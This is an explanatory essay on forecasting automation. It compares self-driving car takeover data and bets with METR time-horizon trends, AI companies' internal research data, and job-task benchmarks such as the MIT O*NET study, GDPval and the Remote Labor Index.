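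None of them published a curve, but there was data to extrapolate. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the safety driver took over from the software. Google's cars, and later Waymo's, gave these figures for each year to November:

| Year | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
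| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. At the end of 2016, a forecaster could have extrapolated when the software would go that far between takeovers. The distance between takeovers had grown about fourfold in a year and needed to grow another 98-fold. At that pace it would take 3.2 years, until early 2020, almost exactly as the industry was predicting.

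That forecast relied on a single year's change, and the next year there was almost no improvement. Data up to 2020 showed a tenfold gain every 3.6 years, which moves the date to 2025. Then the figure got worse, perhaps because Waymo was doing more of its testing in the middle of San Francisco. Takeovers are also a poor proxy for crashes, because safety drivers often step in when nothing would have gone wrong and companies have some choice about what they report.

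### Why each tenfold gain is as hard as the last

A self-driving car that needs help once every 1,000 miles can drive for weeks without a problem, so it looks nearly finished. Improving that to once every 10,000 miles removes 90% of the remaining failures, but it is only the first of the 2.7 tenfold gains needed to reach 500,000 miles. If each tenfold gain takes about as long as the last, the car at 10,000 miles is 37% of the way there. Matching human drivers on deaths, which happen about once every 80 million miles in the United States, would take 4.9 tenfold gains starting from 1,000 miles.

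Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, uses the phrase "march of nines" to describe how going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Engineers fix the common problems first, and the ones that are left are rare and unlike each other. A fault that occurs once in a million miles takes about a million miles of driving to observe. The error rate can therefore fall steadily while cars remain a long way from being reliable enough to drive themselves, especially if the impressive demonstration came after only the first tenfold gain or two.

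Proving that a car is safe is slow as well. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND. If people cause *r* deaths per mile, then 95% confidence requires

miles = ln 20 ÷ *r*

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about two years.

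In radiology, the tests measured only part of the job. The forecasts for self-driving cars relied on an imperfect proxy and an uneven trend, but they failed mainly because forecasters underestimated how reliable the cars had to be, and treated a car that worked nearly all the time as nearly ready.

### The bet

In 2010 the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet about self-driving cars. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because the cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. National Review described the question at the time as whether self-driving cars would be widely available to people without driving licences. The bet came due in March 2026 and Lee won, as he notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

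Unlike most forecasts about automation, a bet has a date, a stated outcome and an opponent who can object if the winner shifts the terms. But its result shows only who won, and leaves out how far off the losing forecast was. If self-driving cars become widely available in 2030, Avent will have missed by four years on a sixteen-year forecast, a quarter of the lead time. That would be more accurate than a typical extrapolation of technology costs, and much more accurate than Hinton's or Zimmer's forecast.

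Whether these predictions come true depends a lot on their wording. Someone without a licence can already get around parts of some cities by driverless taxi, which was much of what Avent had in mind, but most Americans can't. The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have a stricter bet, described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, on whether fully autonomous cars will be on sale or for hire in major cities by January 2030. To count, the cars must be able to drive in all conditions except emergencies and natural disasters. Taxis that stay within a mapped area don't qualify, so Atwood, who bet against, could win even if driverless taxis were common.

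### Driverless taxis today

Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1.53 million rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars had 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data. That rate includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared with the police-recorded rate for human drivers.

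Waymo's cars still need people. Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles. This help is a large part of how the service can operate with imperfect software. A car can often stop and request help when its software is uncertain, and it is much easier to build a car that detects when to stop than one that never needs to. Cost is another issue, because nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter.

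Human drivers still far outnumber driverless cars. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million employed drivers of heavy trucks in 2015 and just over 2 million in 2024, and Uber alone had more than 8 million drivers and couriers worldwide in 2025. If a full-time taxi driver completes about 20 rides a day, Waymo's California rides equal the work of around 2,500 drivers. So people do now ride in driverless cars, several years later than predicted, but the prediction that such cars would be common hasn't yet come true.

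How soon driverless cars become common depends on which growth rate continues. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would double the fleet every six months, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years. At the 50% annual growth rate of Waymo's California rides, it would take more than eleven years. Recent data can also be misleading. Waymo's weekly rides in California fell between April and August 2026, when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and then rose by 24% in September.

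## The length of software tasks AI can complete

Self-driving car companies had one rough measure of progress, the miles between human takeovers, and their forecasts mostly ignored it. Forecasters of software and office work have had a better measure since March 2025, when METR published its time horizons, which estimate the length of tasks AI can complete, and extended the trend. Enough time has passed to check that forecast. OpenAI and Google have also begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own research, so the trend can now be compared with something other than a benchmark.

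### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method starts with how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking out the right file from four names, take seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours.

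METR's testers were software engineers and other specialists with about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR ignored failed attempts, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

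Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and a ratio of five gives a β of 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50-minute horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-minute tasks and about 12% of 8-hour tasks.

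Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted by release date. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months. To find the uncertainty, they redrew the tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single horizon because, if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the line but changes its slope little.

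### Scoring the 2025 forecast

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives about five hours for September 2026.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The two figures roughly agree, since doubling 50 minutes every 3.6 months from February 2025 gives about 30 hours by September 2026.

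The table compares the old trend with METR's later estimates. The last column shows how much later the old trend would have reached the level METR measured.

| Model | Released | Old trend (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) | Forecast too low by (hours) | Forecast too late by (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 9 |
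| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 | 12 | 9.4 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.3 | About 40 | About 35 | 20 |

The old trend would have reached 40 hours in mid-2028, 39 months after it started. That date was 20 months too late, an error of about half the lead time, which is at the high end of the range for forecasts of technology costs. But "about a working week" is approximate. If the true horizon is 20 hours, the forecast was 13 months late, and if it is 80 hours, 27 months late.

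The comparison also mixes three sets of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it changed the tasks in January, and the new estimates mostly fell within the error ranges of the old ones. The November update added much longer tasks, which probably explains some of the difference in the last row, but it can't explain why the error was already growing on the older tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend line to tasks of 167 hours, a working month, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, task length would reach 167 hours in about April 2027, more than a year before that range begins. Their forecast was too slow, whereas Simon and Hinton expected too much too soon.

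### Signs that the trend was speeding up

A forecaster who noticed the faster recent trend in 2025 could have done better. A later version of the paper included OpenAI's o3, whose 110-minute horizon was significantly above the long-run trend. Using only models from 2024 onwards, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days. Extending that trend from a 50-minute horizon gives 13 hours for September 2026 and 40 hours for May 2027. The forecast would have been about eight months late instead of 20.

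The choice of period made a large difference to the forecast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, those rates give roughly 9, 10 and 18 hours for September 2026. Even the fastest rate gives less than half the figure the press later reported.

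Extrapolating from only the most recent period isn't always safe either. Two or three models can determine the slope of a short record, and extending one good year of Waymo's takeover figures would have misled a forecaster. The short record was a better guide here because something about AI development had changed.

The likely cause of the recent acceleration is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its answer passes a check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress did not speed up on a benchmark that recent training had not targeted, although there was too little earlier data to be confident. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also thinks that AI is helping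 to speed up AI research, and estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. A fitted trend line doesn't account for either cause, so it can't show whether the faster rate will last.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model could then do tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 (Cotra, 2026).

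Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative and that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

If the horizon was 40 hours in September and is doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December. That is more than three times her January estimate and a little below her March one. In January she had allowed for the trend to speed up, but not by nearly enough. Her March revision was large for a response to a single new model, but it now looks much more accurate than her January estimate.

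Cotra looked at individual tasks rather than relying on the 12-hour figure, whose 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She also pointed to projects outside the benchmark that would take people weeks or months, such as a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) written by AI agents. A trend fitted to the published horizons would include none of this evidence. Her forecast improved because she knew that the benchmark was running out of hard tasks.

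A forecaster can learn very little from a benchmark in that condition. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. For several months METR could not measure the most important part of the curve well.

### Curves that agree now and disagree later

METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects the S-curve, because it has seen no slowdown.

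But other curves also fit well, so the doubling time could be gradually getting shorter or longer. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling could take the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more. The table shows how many months it would take to reach three targets in each case.

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
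|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 22 | 32 | 49 |

The three curves reach a horizon of one working month less than a month apart, a gap too small to detect given how uncertain each horizon is. They reach ten working years more than two years apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so the horizon becomes infinite by then.

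The time horizon may grow faster than exponentially. A system that could do everything a person can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In METR's notes on the limits of the measure, one of the original paper's main authors considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how the speed-up would go. In one structured model that builds on the time horizon, changing only the assumption about this speed-up moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

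Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split between several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and people nearly always divide year-long ones. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might work together on projects of any size. The time horizon would then stop being a useful limit well before anyone measured a horizon of a year.

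She doubts that this would fully work, since cleanly dividing a six-month project might itself take two months. The approach also requires reliability. At METR's current rate, the 50% horizon reaches 80 hours at about the end of 2026, but if the 80% horizon is still five times shorter, it reaches that length more than eight months later.

### What a doubling measures

A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, the second gain in ability might be much larger or smaller than the first. To show that progress is speeding up, researchers need an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts, as degrees do on a thermometer.

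The time horizon may not solve this, even though an hour is always the same length. It measures how long tasks take people, and nobody has shown that an AI needs as much extra ability to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks as from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and worked out each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems solved it. They found that difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes. Leading models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in task length in those years took little gain in ability. That can't explain the faster growth in 2026, because the relationship is close to a straight line above 30 minutes, at least for the lengths in METR's task set.

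Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without an interval scale as long as the trend stays regular. People extrapolated transistor counts successfully for decades, even though the counts didn't measure usefulness. But without such a scale, regularity is the only reason to expect the trend in task length to continue, and its slope has roughly doubled.

The measured times of the human testers are another possible source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

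These errors are tolerable for forecasting. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error moves every date by a little over four months, and counting the failed attempts moves them by one to two months. However, the growth rate itself could be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical person, so recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

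In notes written nine months after the paper, a METR researcher could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stood by the long-run slope, one doubling every six or seven months, and by the date it implied for month-long tasks, 2030. The slope was a sound measurement of past progress, but within a year METR's own measurements showed faster growth, which implied an earlier date.

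### Tasks unlike the ones METR tests

METR's follow-up research on other fields found horizons in mathematics about as long as those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. For making coffee in the real world, METR's notes put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes.

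METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, so a forecaster can convert these gaps into delays. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. Screen work would therefore follow software 19 to 24 months later at software's current rate, or three to four years later at seven months per doubling. These delays assume that screen work improves as fast as programming, which is doubtful if the recent gains came from training on tasks that a computer can check.

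Time horizons also depend on how well the people being timed know the work. Kwa and colleagues tested AI on a small number of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to make these changes, and AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to between two and eight hours of work by someone who already knows the project, as most paid workers do.

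Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether conditions change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. This is some evidence that the trend also applies to messier tasks, with a delay. But all of the tasks had automatic scoring, so the evidence doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

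METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Epoch AI got a similar result in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the real tasks.

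The November update from METR included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that Sayash Kapoor, whose argument about slow adoption came up earlier, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

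A single set of results like this doesn't show a trend, so it can't be used to predict when AI will do such work well. It does show that a forecast based on the time horizon shouldn't include jobs that consist mainly of deciding what is worth doing.

METR lists several other things that a time horizon doesn't show:

- **How long an AI can work alone.** The hours are human hours, and AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster.
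- **How many small tasks it can do.** Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.
- **What an employer can hand over.** Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, and if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.
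- **How much labour it saves.** If a better model needs half as many corrections, the corrections may take longer, because its mistakes are more complicated.
- **How well it works with others.** METR's tasks involve no colleagues or managers, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean for a real three-year project.

The choice of tasks could also bias the results. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. AI companies can also train their models on anything a computer can grade, so it is hard to write an automatically graded test that doesn't exaggerate how good the models are at real work.

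### Data from inside the AI companies

Companies that use AI for their own research can see how it does on work that wasn't designed as a test. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. By "intern" it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

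OpenAI met the target on time by its own measurements, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) said that agents working without human help succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents had a 79% success rate at checking on training runs but failed on three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

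With a β of 0.86, METR's logistic formula converts the 46% to a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and twenty minutes, about 17 times shorter than a working week. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project, so familiarity could explain the whole gap if OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, which seems likely.

The same formula implies that the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% multiplied the horizon by about 3.4. That happened over seven or eight months, so the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's rate. This is a rough check, since OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. The success rate would rise without the agents improving if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started assigning harder tasks.

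In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more negative conclusion from the company data. He estimates that, for the same models, benchmarks implied an 80% horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI's data did and 41 times longer than Google's did. The gap grows to 133 and 177 times when he compares the company data with the most capable models at the start of September. He puts the benchmark horizon of those models at 26.7 hours, which implies that the real 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

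Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but he thinks they should use it now.

In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from critics. One is that he started from the wrong measure. He estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using horizons METR had measured. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours does look high. If METR's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon should be 7 to 10 hours. That would still leave a very large gap with OpenAI, of 33 to 50 times instead of 133.

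Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and it made METR remove the most informative evidence from its assessment. Naam considers that irresponsible.

The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, could matter most. Suppose agents can't do 15% of tasks, however short, because they lack some permission or piece of information. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, they would have to succeed on 94% of the others. Under METR's formula, with a β of 0.86, the 80% horizon would fall by four fifths and the 50% horizon by about a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero, however good the agents became at everything else. This could also explain why the 80% horizon grew slowly while success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

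Familiarity and impossible tasks could together explain a gap as large as the one Naam found. But OpenAI's agents would still be failing, and an employer with the same problem would need someone to deal with the failures. Some of these obstacles may be quick to remove, for example by giving agents access to more files, and the 80% horizon could then jump. Others may arise because people describe work badly when they haven't yet decided what they want.

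Naam's figures imply much later dates for automation. Going from 12 minutes to a full eight-hour day's work at 80% reliability requires 5.3 doublings, which would take 19 months at METR's latest rate and just over three years at the rate in the 2025 paper. The slow growth Naam found from June to October would make the date later still, but four months is a very short record to extrapolate.

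## AI success rates on sampled job tasks, projected to 2030

Researchers can take a large sample of tasks from many occupations and track over time what percentage AI does acceptably. This is closer to what an employer wants to know than a time horizon is. The projected date of automation depends on what counts as acceptable and how high the percentage must be before anyone hands over the work.

The broadest study of this kind is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. It collected 60,845 ratings of AI answers to 12,078 work scenarios, which covered 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne used.

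### How the MIT study worked

GPT-4 screened 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of their time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios for these tasks, each about 150 words long, with all the information needed to do the work. Forty-one models, the newest from August 2025, answered them in no more than 700 words.

The raters were Americans recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each one checked that a scenario was realistic, rated five models' answers without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times.

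Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see it. A 1 means starting again from scratch, and 4 to 6 means useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use without changes, an 8 matches an average worker and a 9 beats one. Mertens and colleagues counted 7 or more as a success. Across all models, old and new, 60% of answers reached 7, about half reached 8 and 27% got a 9.

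On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose steadily from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. For answers better than an average worker's, they expect 78% to 91%.

Success rates by occupation ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The sample includes only the parts of each job that someone can do in writing, so the repair figure doesn't cover physical work such as fixing a boiler.

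### A short doubling time and a slow climb

In the MIT study, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That looks faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, but it represents quite slow progress. The formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the best models shows why:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀(*t*) + 0.411*r*

Here *t* is the number of minutes the task takes a human and *r* is the model's release date in years since January 2023. For a 90-minute task and a model from August 2025, the log-odds of success are 0.91, which corresponds to a 71% success rate.

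Doubling *t* raises log₁₀(*t*) by 0.301, which lowers the log-odds of success by 0.093. At a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of only about 2 percentage points. A year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds, enough to offset 4.4 doublings. Because each doubling has such a small effect, a year of progress raises a 60% success rate by only about 10 points, and a 70% rate by less than 9.

The doubling time is short because success rates barely fall as tasks get longer. In METR's data on software tasks, success rates fall about four times as steeply, so the same yearly gain in success would double task length only every nine or ten months.

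A flat curve also makes the time horizon very sensitive to the chosen success rate. For a model released in August 2025, the formula gives a horizon of about 67 hours at 60% success, two and a half hours at 70%, and less than three minutes at 80%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Their results for the strictest standard, a score of 9, also support this choice. Task length doubled fastest at that standard, every 1.6 months, even though the failure rate fell slowest, taking 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

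Random errors in raters' time estimates, *t*, could explain part of the flatness. Mertens and colleagues calculated that these estimates would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 on a typical task to flatten a curve as steep as METR's into the one they found, which they consider implausible. Raters may also find it hard to judge a 700-word answer to a task that would take a person days, which would flatten the curve too.

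### How the required success rate moves the date

At the minimum standard, failure rates in the MIT study halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. METR thinks some tasks require a 98% success rate. If the best models failed on 30% of tasks in August 2025 and failures keep halving at that pace, AI would reach 98% between 2034 and 2036, since getting from 30% to 2% takes 3.9 halvings, or 8.6 to 10.9 years.

The table repeats this for other success rates, and compares it with dates from the fitted formula for a 90-minute task.

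| Required success rate | If failures keep halving every 2.2–2.8 years | From the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2026–27 | 2026 |
| 90% | 2029–30 | 2028 |
| 95% | 2031–32 | 2030 |
| 98% | 2034–36 | 2032 |
| 99% | 2036–39 | 2034 |

An employer who needs a 98% success rate would wait four to six and a half years longer than one who accepts 90%. Both columns are based on the same data and the same assumption that progress continues at its recent pace.

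The columns differ because Mertens and colleagues measured the failure rate's halving time in the middle of their data, where models failed on about 30% to 50% of tasks. In the formula, the odds of failure fall by a third each year. When failures are rare, the odds nearly equal the failure rate, so the failure rate halves every 1.7 years, faster than in the middle of the data.

There is little evidence for choosing between them, because the data stop at a little over 70%. Mertens and colleagues got similar projections with another common type of curve, but they had no data above that level to test it either. The raters also scored only AI answers, so nobody knows how often an experienced worker's answer would have scored 7. If workers would succeed 90% of the time, requiring 98% from AI would be stricter than what employers require of people.

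### What the sample leaves out

The projection of 88% to 97% applies to a selection of work that favours AI. The initial screening removed 37% of O*NET tasks, mostly physical ones. Each remaining task became a self-contained question with a written answer, so the models never had to find a missing file, use a company's software or ask a colleague what the request meant. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company may find it difficult, expensive or illegal to give AI the information included in these questions.

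The researchers consider their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress will continue at the pace of recent years. They expect that pace to be hard to sustain, since computing power for the largest models has already grown by several orders of magnitude and algorithms may be improving more slowly. The trend is also based on models released over little more than a year, so a projection to 2030 extends several times further ahead than the data go back. This probably makes the estimated slope the main source of error.

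Researchers could check the formula now. It predicts that the best models of December 2026 should succeed on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. If the true figure is much higher, the projection isn't an upper bound.

### GDPval: AI against professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter standard and more realistic tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Many tasks come with files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the result might be a slide deck or a video. The median task among the 220 used for the main results takes a person five hours.

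Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work at least as good.

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 12.5%, o3 scored 35.2% and GPT-5 scored 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues described the improvement in OpenAI's models as roughly linear, so a forecaster in October 2025 could reasonably have extended a straight line. Scores rose 26.5 points in the 15 months between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. At that rate, the score would reach 46% in December 2025 and 67% in December 2026.

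OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.2 therefore passed the forecast for December 2026 a year early. Starting the trend line from Claude Opus 4.1 instead would have given a forecast of 76% for December 2026, which GPT-5.4 had passed by March.

A high score doesn't save as much time as it might seem to, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for a professional who tries the AI once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

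expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

On average, professionals took 404 minutes to do a task alone, and checking the AI's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If the professional checks every attempt and redoes the failed ones, the expected time is 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, but using it made the work only 12% faster.

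With these figures, AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, which GPT-4o did not. At an 83% success rate, the work takes about 182 minutes, less than half as long as without AI. Even a model that never failed would save at most 72% of the time if someone still spent 109 minutes checking its work. The largest gains come when the employer can stop checking, which depends on how bad the failures are. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work judged about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is about one in 55 of all the tasks.

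GDPval tasks are also more clearly defined than real work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving it to work out more for itself. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with AI's usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job.

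### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The hardest of the three tests, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and games. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200 (the average was $633). Three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

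The test still leaves out a lot of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and the projects they kept cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelancing site.

In October 2025 the best system, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects and the worst 0.8%. Those scores represent six projects and two, too few to support a trend. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. A straight line through the two best scores gives 5.8% for June 2026, and an exponential curve gives 7%. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The exponential curve would not have reached that level until the end of the year.

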